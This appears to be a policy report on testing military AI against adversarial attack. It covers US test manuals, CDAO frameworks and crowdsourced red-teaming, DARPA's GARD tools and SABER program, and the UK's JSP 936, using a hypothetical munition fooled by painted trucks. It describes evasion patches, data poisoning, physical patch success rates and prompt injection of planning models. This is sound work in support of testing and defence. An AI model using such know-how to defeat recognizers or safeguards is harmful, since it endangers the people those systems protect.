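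### What the munition's program manager would have to do

Suppose the munition goes through the ordinary acquisition process and uses a recognizer that the contractor trained on labeled photographs. The steps below would deal with attacks on the recognizer. Steps marked "required" are mandatory under a manual, while the manager may decline those marked "advised."

1. Set up the test teams (required). The manager forms an overall test team that includes AI experts, a group for survivability and lethality, and a cyber group.
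2. Assess how an enemy would attack (required). The team must consider threats unique to AI components. It decides for itself whether these include painted trucks, poisoned photographs and captured munitions.
3. Secure access in the contract (required). Testers need the training data and the contractor's own evaluation results. A clause making the contractor retrain a recognizer that fails an attack test is only advised.
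4. Set a figure, such as finding 80% of painted trucks (advised). Some criteria are required for each major decision, but none has to mention attack.
5. Attack the model in the laboratory (advised, or required on a strict reading of the live-fire rules). The red team might get two weeks and 10,000 queries.
6. Test the munition's software and radio link against cyberattack (required). The cyber group has to consider poisoning and extraction.
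7. Get the overall test plan approved before operational and live-fire testing (required).
8. Reserve test images that the contractor has not seen (required). Including painted vehicles among them is the testers' choice.
9. Test the recognizer against evasion (required). The number of trucks, the patterns and the red team's knowledge are for the plan to settle.
10. Report how enemy concealment reduces the weapon's effect (required). Stating an attack success rate is advised at most.
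11. Set the triggers for retesting and keep the risk assessment current after fielding (required).

Most of the steps are compulsory, but the manager or the testers decide almost everything about how demanding they are. A program could include evasion in its testing by painting 100 trucks with patterns from a red team that had studied the model, or by draping camouflage nets over three trucks and flying past them twice.

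If the recognizer missed 40 of the 100 painted trucks, the manager would have to report how paint reduced the weapon's effect. The manager is supposed to have planned time and money for fixing the weakness and testing again. The manuals would not automatically stop the program. If the plan contained the 80% figure, the munition would have failed a criterion that it "needs to meet". But programs update their plans at each major decision, so officials could lower the figure. For a major program, the official in charge weighs the test results before deciding on full-rate production, and could approve it despite the weakness.

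A program that answers an urgent request from troops still needs a test strategy, but Manual 5000.100 only requires its testing to be rigorous enough to evaluate critical questions rapidly, and it allows some live-fire testing after deployment. An evasion test scheduled for that later stage would satisfy the plan, but an enemy might attempt an evasion attack before the test takes place.

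## The CDAO's test frameworks and red-team exercises

The operational test manual requires programs to test evasion but leaves the testers to decide how. Directive 3000.09 makes the CDAO responsible for issuing guidance on testing AI in weapons. Since the start of 2024, the CDAO has published four test frameworks and a toolkit for generative AI, and has run red-team exercises on chatbots. The frameworks come closest to that guidance, although they are meant for all the department's AI-enabled systems, from office software to munitions.

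### Four frameworks, four levels of testing

CDAO (2024) announced the frameworks on May 20, 2024. Separate frameworks cover the AI model by itself, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and operational testing. The operational testing framework is dated April 2024. The CDAO's testing page, which still listed the frameworks in July 2026, describes them as guides to "what to consider" in a test strategy.

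Slides that the CDAO presented in February 2024 define the scope of each framework. The table pairs each definition with a measure of how well the invented munition copes with paint. The measures are examples for this weapon, and a program would have to choose its own.

| Framework | What testers evaluate | A measure for painted vehicles | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Models and data, on aspects of performance that depend on the system and mission | Recall under attack | Share of painted trucks that the recognizer reports in still images |
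| Systems integration | Reliability, functionality, compatibility and security of the model inside a system | Missed-pass rate | Share of flights over a painted truck in which the munition never steers toward it |
| Human systems integration | Whether the system helps people understand their surroundings, decide and carry out the mission | False-target rejection rate | Share of wrongly reported targets that the operator refuses to attack |
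| Operational testing | Representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries | Attack success rate | Share of the enemy's attempts, under a stated threat model, that make the strike fail |

These levels can give very different results for the same pattern. Suppose the recognizer misses a painted truck in 60% of single images, and the munition takes ten images per pass and needs to recognize the truck in only one. If the misses were independent, the munition would fly past on only 0.6% of passes (0.6^10). But if the pattern works whenever the sun is at a certain angle, the recognizer will tend to miss the truck in all ten images or in none, and the munition could fly past on up to 60% of passes. Testing the model alone can't distinguish these cases, so the program also needs to test the whole munition.

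Testers should also measure the operator's contribution under attack. If a pattern makes the recognizer report a bus as a tank 40% of the time, and the operator rejects three out of four of those reports, the false report still gets past the operator 10% of the time. An operator who has just seen the recognizer get 100 targets right may look less carefully at the next one, so a rejection rate from a trial with only a few obvious errors could be much too high.

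### Where the enemy comes in

Of the four definitions, only the one for operational testing mentions an adversary. The definition for systems integration includes "security", which a team could easily take to mean the security of the software and the radio link. The definition for models could cover adversarial robustness, since robustness would be relevant to performance on a mission against painted trucks, but the team has to make that connection itself. A program could therefore follow all four definitions and not test against an adversary until operational testing, when the recognizer costs more to fix.

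The operational definition also refers to "realistic" adversaries, a weaker word than the directive's "adaptive." Trucks with Russian-style stripes would be realistic, but they would not adapt. Suppose that each new pattern has a one in ten chance of defeating the recognizer, regardless of earlier patterns. A test with one pattern would usually make the munition look safe, but an enemy who could try 20 patterns and keep whichever worked would have an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^20). A test report could give the success rate as 10% or 88%, depending on whether it counted single patterns or whole campaigns, so a reader would need to know how many tries the attacker had.

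### Advice for testers who are new to AI

According to the CDAO's slides, the frameworks aim only to get testers without AI expertise to roughly an 80–90% solution. That is a sensible aim for a department short of specialists. When the CDAO was new, its chief of test and evaluation, Jon Elliott, told DefenseScoop that the workforce was "critical" and that the department's test experts were always in high demand.

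For adversarial attack, though, the missing 10–20% could matter more than its size suggests. A tester with general training can plan trials in rain and at dusk, work out a sample size and check that the test images resemble the battlefield. Designing a strong adversarial pattern, or recognizing that a contractor has used a weak attack, takes specialist skill. A team could follow the general advice and still miss a weakness that an enemy specialist would find. The frameworks might help such a team most by showing it that it needs outside help.

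The CDAO's test frameworks are not compulsory, because frameworks are not among the Department of Defense's five types of binding document. The department's developmental guidebook has a section on them, but it is also only advice. The CDAO hoped to go further, since its slides list "implementing best practices as policy" as a way to help testers. The operational test office issued the binding rule on evasion seven months after the frameworks, in Department of Defense Manual 5000.101.

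Each program therefore has to set any pass mark in its own contract or test plan. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants the CDAO to do more of this centrally. Its *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends standard AI safety thresholds during procurement and red-teaming before deployment, and describes the existing benchmarking pilots as vendor-led.

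If a buyer sets a threshold before choosing a contractor, such as detecting 80% of painted trucks, it can compare bids on that basis and reject those that fall short. Adding the threshold after the award requires a contract change that the government has to pay for. A single threshold for the whole department would have to suit both a munition and software that sorts invoices. The CDAO could more usefully standardize how programs state their thresholds, including the attacker's knowledge and number of tries, and let buyers choose the figure.

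### The generative AI toolkit

The CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a version of the Responsible AI Toolkit for generative AI on December 11, 2024. This version turns an earlier department memorandum on generative AI into assessments for project leaders. It keeps the original toolkit's structure and much of its content, adds or changes some questions, and lists 33 more tools.

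The hypothetical munition's recognizer is a predictive model, so the new toolkit largely does not apply to it. The toolkit would apply if the department used a language model to help plan the munition's strikes. Such a model would be open to indirect prompt injection, and Manual 5000.101 does not yet cover it.

The toolkit's most useful feature for security may be its prescreening guide, which helps a team decide whether generative AI is the right technology. A planner who needs to sort targets by distance, for example, can use ordinary software. Because that software takes no prompts, it rules out prompt injection entirely, which none of the defenses NIST lists can guarantee.

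Like the original, the new toolkit is voluntary. The CDAO describes it as a "technical resource" to support a federated approach, in which each part of the department governs its own projects. Two services could therefore use the same language model for similar planning work, with only one of them red-teaming it first.

In early 2024, according to CDO Magazine, the CDAO also engaged the company Scale AI to help create a test framework for language models, with benchmarks written for the department's uses. Benchmarks let a buyer compare products on equal terms, but because their questions are fixed, a model could do well on all of them and still fail on a new prompt from an attacker. A supplier that got hold of the questions could also train its model on them.

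### Red-teaming by volunteers

The CDAO has also organized people to attack models. Its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming program recruits large groups, rather than a small team of specialists, to look for faults. CDO Magazine reports that in January 2024 the CDAO began an AI "bias bounty," which pays people for the flaws they find. The department's release on a later exercise, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, mentions a red-team exercise with a financial bounty in spring 2024, which may have been part of the same effort.

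The later exercise has the most public detail. The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) dates it to fall 2024, and the department announced the results on January 2, 2025. The CDAO worked on the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and health care analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the services.

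DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) describes the exercise, whose participants volunteered after an announcement. They tried three popular language models for summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They were told to imitate real situations in military medicine with fictional cases, so that no patient's records entered the models. The organizers hid the models' identities to prevent bias, and the department declined to name them afterward.

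The volunteers produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases. A department spokesperson told DefenseScoop that these included demographic bias, but would share little else. The department planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, and the CDAO was writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises.

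Readers cannot derive an attack success rate from the 800 findings, because the department did not publish the number of attempts. If 200 volunteers each held 10 conversations, and each finding came from a different conversation, 40% of conversations would have revealed a problem. With 100 conversations each, the share would be 4%. The total also combines three models and two tasks, so one poor model could have produced most of the findings.

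The exercise also had volunteers play doctors and analysts using the chatbot for its intended purpose, rather than enemies attacking it. This is a good way to find biased or mistaken answers, such as worse advice for one group of patients, which can occur without an attack. It would be a poor way to find out whether a hostile intelligence service could plant false information in a patient's record and have the model repeat it, unless some of the volunteers happened to try.

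No finding automatically stopped a system, either. DefenseScoop reports that, according to officials, if the two uses counted as "covered AI" under a White House national security memorandum, they would follow its risk management practices once fielded. The military has since adopted AI for work similar to the note-summarizing task. According to the Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026), from October 31 to December 11, 2025, the agency tried out a tool that records appointments and drafts clinical notes. Citing the success of that limited release, it introduced the tool in military hospitals and clinics worldwide in 2026.

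### What carries over to a munition

The medical exercise shows that the department can recruit 200 volunteers with relevant expertise, give them software and instructions for trying to break a model, and collect the results without exposing private data. It is now harder to doubt that a crowd of non-specialists can find anything useful, as a program manager might reasonably have done before 2024.

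Chatbots, however, are much easier to attack in bulk, because a volunteer only has to type and can try again a minute later. If 200 volunteers made 20 attempts each, they would produce 4,000 results. A range crew that flew 40 passes a day over painted trucks would need 100 days to produce as many, and would have to repaint the trucks many times.

Secrecy is a further obstacle. A clinician can discuss a bad answer about a fictional patient fairly freely, but a pattern that defeats a munition would be useful to an enemy, and 200 volunteers would be a lot of people to trust with it. The program could give them a stand-in model trained on public images, but a pattern that fooled the stand-in would not necessarily fool the real recognizer, so specialists would have to test the best candidates against the real one in secret.

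The munition is easier to test in one respect, because it is usually obvious whether it found the truck. Deciding whether medical advice is biased takes a clinician's judgment, and two clinicians may disagree. A weapons exercise could therefore count every attempt and every success and publish the success rate, at least within the department. The medical exercise had no such rate.

The best idea to borrow is probably the CDAO's choice of clinicians, whom it asked because they know what patients ask and what a bad answer looks like. For a target recognizer, the equivalent would be tank crews, drivers and camouflage instructors, who know how to hide a vehicle with materials at hand. They could propose disguises on simulated images, and a program could paint or build the most successful ones for the range. This would complement the specialists' computed patterns, since attackers outside the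 laboratory have often relied on simple methods.

### Who has the task now

The CDAO still formally holds the task the directive assigns it, because the 2023 text remains in force. But since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who now oversees both guidance on testing AI and the standards for developmental testing. The operational test office remains separate.

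This could help with the frameworks' main weakness, which is that they are not binding. An under secretary can approve instructions and manuals, so advice from the CDAO's testers can now become a binding rule in fewer steps. Developmental testing has no rule on evasion, and the model framework would be a natural starting point for one.

The same arrangement could also push testing aside, because the CDAO's main job is increasingly to get AI into use. DefenseScoop reports that in December 2024, after closing Task Force Lima, which had studied generative AI, the office set up a cell to deliver AI capabilities faster. The spokesperson described the red-team program as complementary to that effort. Testing can complement it by showing commanders which systems to trust, but an office responsible for speeding adoption has less reason to publicize an attack that would delay a popular system.

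The Responsible AI office has vacancies, but it is unclear how many of the staff who wrote the test frameworks remain to do this work. The rewritten Directive 3000.09 could also move the work elsewhere. The frameworks date from spring 2024, before the manual that made evasion testing compulsory. A revision would help weapons programs most if it explained how to meet that requirement, specifying how strong the attacker should be, how many patterns to try and what to report.

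## DARPA's GARD program and the tools it passed to defense testers

The Pentagon's publicly available software for the evasion tests that Manual 5000.101 requires comes largely from the research program Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the Pentagon, announced GARD in 2019 and planned to wind it down in fiscal 2024.

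### Theory, defenses and a separate evaluator

When DARPA (2019) announced the program, defenses mostly protected models against specific attacks defined in advance. DARPA's *GARD* web page lists broader aims: to work out in theory why models are vulnerable, find the properties that make them robust, and develop defenses against whole categories of attack. Budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) also cite "weak methods for testing and evaluation" as a reason for the poor state of defenses.

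DARPA planned several awards for theory and defenses and one for evaluation, according to the program's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams in a four-year effort. Two Six Technologies, a defense research company, built the test bed.

Vassilev and colleagues gave the main reason to separate designing defenses from evaluating them. Designers tend to test their own defenses too gently, and other researchers then break them. A separate evaluator also makes scores comparable by running the same attacks on every team's defense. Weapons programs have the same problem with contractors, who know their recognizer best but have the least interest in finding a pattern that defeats it.

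### What GARD released

DARPA made GARD's evaluation tools public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), IBM's library of attacks and defenses, began outside GARD. According to its documentation, ART's evasion attacks include patches, textures and a "boundary attack" that needs only the model's decisions. The boundary attack would be useful to a government tester whose contractor delivers the recognizer without access to its internals. Armory, Two Six's test bed, runs ART's attacks and records the results. APRICOT, from MITRE, is a set of photographs of printed patches in real places.

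The fourth product is a set of training materials from Google Research. It includes what DARPA calls "test dummies", which represent common approaches to building a defense, and evaluators can practice on them before attacking a real one. This may be the most neglected of the four products, although unskilled evaluators produce only weak attacks even when they have an attack tool. Bruce Draper, then GARD's manager, described techniques for defending already-trained models as "brand new" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, so few testers could have had much practice.

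### How an Armory evaluation runs

To evaluate the hypothetical munition's recognizer, a tester would choose the model and a set of labeled images, then a scenario that sets the threat model. The scenario might allow the attacker to change only the pixels within a small square. In the original version of Armory, the tester wrote these choices into a configuration file, and Armory started a container, a packaged copy of the software that runs the same way on another computer. A second laboratory could therefore repeat the evaluation exactly.

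The current version, armory-library, evaluates the model on normal images, then on attacked images, and again with a defense in place. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, an entry in an index of open-source software, lists the scores the tool can calculate at each stage, including precision, recall and mean average precision. The tester can export the attacked images, which a red team could use to choose patterns to print. Because every attack and defense follows ART's format, a tester can swap one attack for another without rebuilding the evaluation.

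Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* (2021) gives results for a detector on 100 images from xView, a public collection of overhead imagery. The detector scored a mean average precision of 0.284 out of 1 on clean images. A baseline defense lowered the clean score to 0.232. Two attacks, each run at three patch sizes, also lowered the scores.

| Attack | Patch size in pixels | Score without defense | Score with defense |
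|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 50 × 50 | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| Masked PGD | 75 × 75 | 0.071 | 0.094 |
| Masked PGD | 100 × 100 | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Robust DPatch | 50 × 50 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| Robust DPatch | 75 × 75 | 0.184 | 0.146 |
| Robust DPatch | 100 × 100 | 0.173 | 0.165 |

PGD (projected gradient descent) repeatedly changes pixels in whatever direction increases the model's error, and the masked version changes only those inside the patch. With a 75 × 75 pixel patch, masked PGD cut the detector's score to a quarter of its clean value, while Robust DPatch, with a patch of the same size, cut it to 65%. A tester who had run only Robust DPatch would have reported a much safer detector. A weapons requirement that fixed the patch size but not the strength of the attack would still let testers rely on the weaker attack.

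The defense improved the attacked score in only two of the six cases. In the better of these, it raised the attacked score by 0.023 and lowered the score on clean images by 0.052. If the enemy attacks a share p of images, the defense helps overall only when 0.023p is greater than 0.052(1 − p), which means p must be above about 69%. This threshold is a rough guide, since mean average precision does not combine exactly in this way. By this estimate, if the enemy painted a third of its trucks, the detector would do better without the defense.

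These figures come from an old version of Armory and a detector that was poor to begin with, so they are a poor guide to how a modern recognizer would score. In an earlier image-classification baseline, a model's accuracy fell from 93% on clean images to 23% when Armory added a patch and to 6% when it spread a single disturbance over the whole image. An enemy could use paint to create something like the patch, but not the image-wide disturbance.

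A single score also hides the type of error. For its simulated overhead scenes, Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* separately reports how often the detector misses an object, how many false objects it detects per image, and how often it assigns the wrong category. Separate figures would be more useful for testing a weapon, because Directive 3000.09 treats an attack on a bus much more seriously than a missed tank.

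### The handover to the CDAO

Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said in March 2024 that DARPA had given the CDAO some of GARD's tools and capabilities, according to DefenseScoop. He did not list them. He called the CDAO a natural partner because it could share the tools across the department and customize them for military uses. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.

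The handover had already begun by then. Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge* (2022) reports that in November 2022 the CDAO invited industry to help with the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a suite of compatible software tools for testing AI models. Two Six released a rebuilt version of Armory in October 2023 and credits both its DARPA contract and an Army JATIC contract. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a slide deck from the month before Turek spoke, lists ART and Armory among JATIC's tools.

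JATIC tests the model by itself, starting with image classification and object detection. The CDAO says it does this because such tools work across many missions and later stages of testing need specialist knowledge of each system. JATIC's tools therefore suit the laboratory test that Manual 5000.101 seems to make optional, but not tests of the whole munition. The slides list a lack of tools for "operationally-realistic conditions" as one of the main problems JATIC faces. The Natural Robustness Toolkit, from the software company Kitware, partly fills this gap by simulating the effects of real sensors on an image. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes a one-year, $2.2 million award to continue work on the toolkit and a companion tool.

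### What testers can use now

The original Armory is retired. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, Two Six limited it to GARD's researchers and directed everyone else to armory-library, and its code last changed in January 2024. Armory-library was still active in July 2025, the date of the latest change Ecosyste.ms had recorded by that September. Only three people had contributed to it in the previous year, and the index counted 61 downloads in a month. These figures suggest that few people use it outside its developers' circle, although public downloads would not include copies on the Pentagon's internal networks.

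Armory-library's listed requirements fix ART at version 1.15.1, but ART had reached version 1.19 by January 2025, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.19* from LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that now hosts the toolbox. A tester who installs armory-library as listed would therefore get an older collection of attacks, and should check what the newer versions added before reporting that a recognizer resisted every attack in the library.

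HEART, the Hardened Extensions of the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit (ART), is probably the most convenient choice for a defense tester. IBM Research built it for JATIC, with a smaller selection of ART's attacks and a version for people who write little code. Its documentation sorts attacks by whether an enemy could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make and how much the attacker knows, which covers most of what a reader of a test report would need. In July 2026 the documentation was online, and the CDAO still listed JATIC as a resource on its testing page.

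HEART's *DoD Tutorial* follows Amelia, a fictional Defense Department engineer testing whether a drone's object detector resists attack. She runs the detector on five drone photographs and gets a perfect clean score of 1. That score is guaranteed because the tutorial's code uses the detector's own confident detections as the correct answers. This method can measure how far an attack changes the output, but not how accurate the detector is. A program that copied the example without changing the answers and the sample size could report a perfect score for a detector that missed half the trucks in the photographs. Amelia also already has the model and its data, which a real tester might have to negotiate for in the contract.

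DARPA, the CDAO and the tools' developers do not appear to have named any weapon program that has used these tools. The CDAO's slides mention test support to "various" AI programs without identifying them, and DOT&E, the operational test office, directs readers to the GARD tools on its website. Classified programs could be using the tools, but the public record shows only that they are available to weapons testers.

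### From a digital image to a fielded sensor

Most of these evaluations insert the attack into an image file. An enemy would have to put it on a real object, such as a truck, where dust, shadow and viewing angle change how it looks to the camera. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) measured how much difference this makes. They designed 60 patches, each meant to make one of three detectors report an object that was not there, such as a suitcase. When designing each patch, they simulated changes of position, size and rotation so that it would still work after printing. Twenty volunteers then took 1,011 phone photographs of the printed patches, indoors and outdoors.

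The table compares results for the same patches pasted into digital images and photographed in the physical world. Each detector was tested on the patches designed for it. A "targeted" success means the detector reported the chosen object, and an "untargeted" success means it reported any object at the patch.

| Detector | Targeted, digital | Targeted, photographed | Untargeted, digital | Untargeted, photographed |
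|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Testers cannot predict the result in photographs by dividing the digital result by a fixed number. In photographs, the targeted rate fell to about a third of its digital value for one detector and less than a tenth for another. In one pairing it rose, with patches designed for SSD fooling Faster R-CNN into reporting the chosen object 8% of the time digitally and 14% in photographs. A digital test could therefore rank two recognizers in the wrong order.

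Part of the drop probably comes from patch size. Braunegg and colleagues pasted patches that covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones generally covered about 2% of the pixels, and larger patches worked better. As a munition dives, a patch fills more of its camera's view. A pattern too small to have any effect from 500 meters up could start to work partway down, so a test from a single height would be a poor guide. APRICOT tested only patches that create false objects, so its rates can't be applied to paint that hides a tank.

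GARD did not fully close the gap itself. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), the program's seventh evaluation pasted patches digitally into scenes from a driving simulator. The paper recreated those scenes and had the simulator draw the patch as part of the surroundings, so that it took on the scene's light and perspective. This is a reasonable compromise between pasting a patch into an image and painting a real truck. But simulators need checking too. In *ALLUDE* (2026), which describes a newer simulator for physical attacks, the detector missed the object in 14 of 100 sampled conditions with no attack. If an attack pattern worked in half of the other 86, a tester who counted every miss as a success for the attack would report a rate of 57% instead of the correct 50%.

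Physical attacks could work better for an enemy than they did in APRICOT. In its photographs, Faster R-CNN reported a false object at 43% of the patches designed for it, though volunteers had placed the patches wherever they liked. An enemy would choose the spot and drop the designs that failed. Digital tests may still exaggerate the threat. In announcing its next program on its website, DARPA acknowledged that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratory conditions, with complete control of the data and access to the model.

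Defenses also have to cope with physical patches. *Segment and Complete* (2021) marked the exact outline of every patch in APRICOT's photographs, then used the photographs to test a defense that finds and removes patches. The outlook for aerial images was worse in *ARMOR* (2026), which studies detectors whose developers have little training data, a common position for a military program. In its tests, a leading method of locating patches found only one of two in an example image, and the researchers suspect that ordinary features such as construction sites confuse it. They also tried adversarial training on an existing model, but left the results out of their comparison because the training was unstable and the outcome poor.

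### SABER and the move to the field

DARPA's next program, SABER, moves testing into the field. Its manager, Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told prospective contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist" in the department. The program aims to build a red team that other organizations could copy. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown" because nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings.

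The red team will combine physical attacks, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that testers had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also interfere with the sensors, the data feeds or the surroundings. A team with all these skills could test jamming together with a physical attack such as paint.

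SABER plans two nine-month exercises, each with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail its reconnaissance or strike mission, a problem close to that of the invented munition. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that attackers will get different levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none, and will have to deal with several sensors at once, such as a camera and a thermal imager on the drone. Testing at different levels of access could show how much an enemy gains by recovering an unexploded munition.

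Bastian scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack on a normalized scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed under attack (P = 0.8), T and C are both 0.6, and the weights are equal. R is then 1.5. The program's goal for the last experiment is a 40% improvement, to 2.1, and the red team could reach it by cutting T and C to about 0.31 without slowing the vehicle any further.

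Counting time and cost makes sense because an attack that a platoon can prepare in an afternoon is more dangerous than one that takes a laboratory a year. But the score describes the red team, so a buyer who wants to know whether a drone is good enough would need P by itself. Bastian's slides also call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, which is confusing because 1/R gets smaller as the attacks get better.

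SABER leaves out generative AI and does not develop defenses, although its red team will share what it learns with the teams whose systems it attacks. Those teams may learn of weaknesses but get no money from SABER to fix them. The operational test office is a program partner, so SABER's methods can reach weapons testing through that office, whereas GARD's tools reached it only through the CDAO.

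The program launched in 2025, but its contracts came later. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks, which brings a maker of JATIC tools into the red team. The 24-month plan allows four months for preparation before the first exercise. If the plan began with BAE's contract, the ground vehicle exercise would run until about March 2027 and the drone exercise until the end of that year.

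As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published results from any exercise. Few may become public later, because the exercises take place at the Secret level or higher and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

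## The UK's JSP 936 on dependable AI

JSP 936, Britain's main policy on military AI, requires teams to analyze how an enemy might attack, report the weaknesses they know about, and have a responsible person accept the remaining risk. It has no equivalent of the American rule that testers must try to evade a weapon's AI. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) sets policy for the Ministry of Defence and the armed services. Part 1 of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), contains the rules and reached version 1.1 in November 2024. Part 2 contains guidance.

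The policy covers much more than weapons. The ministry's examples include object recognition in surveillance systems, reinforcement learning in autonomous systems, and language models for human resources. It therefore applies to a drone that learned to maneuver by trial and error and to a language model that helps plan strikes. The US manual on testing AI leaves out both for now.

### What "must" and "should" mean

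In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, and "should" marks good practice that staff ought to consider and apply as far as possible. Its "should" is therefore weaker than the Pentagon's.

In the cover note, the ministry also softens "must", calling the policy "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Under the note, teams that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is candid, but the note gives no deadline, so a project manager could cite it for years to justify not complying.

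### The clauses on deliberate attack

The clauses most relevant to the invented munition are spread across the sections on ethics, verification, safety and security. An attack surface is all the points where an attacker can interfere with a system. The operational design domain is the range of conditions in which developers intend a system to work and have shown that it works.

| Paragraph | Verb | Duty | What it could mean for the munition |
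|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | Must | Define performance targets and demonstrate them with confidence that matches the risk of failure | A required share of trucks found, painted or not |
| 79 | Must | Analyze reasonable security threats in the intended operating context | A written analysis that includes paint |
| 81 | Should | Make the adversarial attack surface as small as reasonably practicable | Limits on who can alter the training photographs |
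| 81 | Must | Report remaining known vulnerabilities to the risk owner | A report on any pattern known to hide a truck |
| 170 | Must | Demonstrate the AI across its operational design domain, including realistic edge cases | Flights in all the intended conditions |
| 171 | Must | Demonstrate safe behavior on inputs from outside that domain | Flights over objects and scenes the recognizer was not built for |
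| 193 | Should | Cover predictable behavior in adversarial environments in risk analyses | An assessment of what enemy crews would do |
| 197 | Must | Cover interference by adversaries in security analyses | An assessment of misleading images and poisoned photographs |

Paragraph 197 of JSP 936 describes the threat more precisely than Directive 3000.09 does. It covers an adversary who causes an incorrect output through "a misleading input", which would include a painted roof. It also covers poisoned data and breaches of privacy. But it requires only analysis, so an engineer could write that a computed pattern might hide a truck, rate this as unlikely, and move on to the next threat without testing such a pattern.

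The duty to report vulnerabilities applies only to known ones, which gives a team a reason not to look. A project can avoid having to report paint patterns that fool its model by never testing for them. The threat analysis in paragraph 79 limits this problem, because it should lead the team to consider paint as a threat. Still, a warning that paint "may reduce performance" is much less useful to the risk owner than a finding that one pattern hid 40 trucks out of 100.

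The advice on the attack surface has two qualifications, "should" and "reasonably practicable". The second comes from British safety law and lets a team weigh the cost of a measure against the risk it removes. The munition's camera has to look at the battlefield, so the team can't close off that route of attack, but it can limit the damage. Paragraph 75 requires measures that constrain a system's behavior, for example by place, time or function. A munition that can dive only inside an area of roadless open country is unlikely to hit a painted bus, however badly an enemy fools its recognizer.

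JSP 936 comes closest to requiring a test against adversarial attack in paragraph 36, which covers robots and autonomous systems that the ministry buys from the civilian market. The project must identify how military conditions differ from those the product was designed for, and test the AI to understand any drop in performance. It should pay particular attention to what an adversary might do. If the munition were a commercial drone with a civilian vehicle detector, its tests ought to include trucks painted to fool the detector. JSP 936 has no such clause for munitions designed for the army from the start, which is odd because an enemy would use painted trucks against those too.

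JSP 936 has firmer rules on poisoning. Projects must assure and document where all training and test data came from, whether the ministry or a supplier provided it, partly so that the data "does not contain adversarially introduced vulnerabilities". *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Britain signed an agreement on August 24 that gives it access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs and lets it train military AI on battlefield data. This data could be much more useful than photographs from a British range because it may show how Russian vehicles look in combat, but it carries the same poisoning risk as any combat footage. A provenance record can confirm which drone filmed a truck and when, but not whether the truck was painted to mislead models trained on the footage.

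### Is a painted truck inside the domain?

If trucks painted with stripes belong to the munition's operational design domain, the project must show that the recognizer meets its requirements on them. If they fall outside it, paragraph 171 requires only safe behavior, and a munition that flies past a tank and lands in an empty field has arguably behaved safely. Paragraph 78 goes somewhat further, requiring the team to define and demonstrate an "appropriate response" to inputs that it can reasonably expect but did not design for. Striped trucks are certainly among these, but the team decides what counts as appropriate.

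Paragraph 177 of JSP 936 describes the approved domain as the environment in which the AI has been shown to perform acceptably, which gives a development team a lot of say over the domain's boundary. A team whose recognizer fails on painted trucks could leave them out of the approved domain and still comply with the policy. This can be reasonable, since a commander who knows the limit can choose another weapon. It becomes a serious problem once the enemy has painted most of its trucks, because the munition then has few targets left within its approved domain.

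JSP 936 also requires users to monitor the operating environment, at a rate that suits the context, to ensure that the AI stays within its domain. This accounts for enemy changes better than Directive 3000.09 does, because new paint on a target takes the munition outside its domain even if its software hasn't changed. But a munition that misses often destroys itself and its images, so users would need a video link or observers' reports to learn that paint was the cause.

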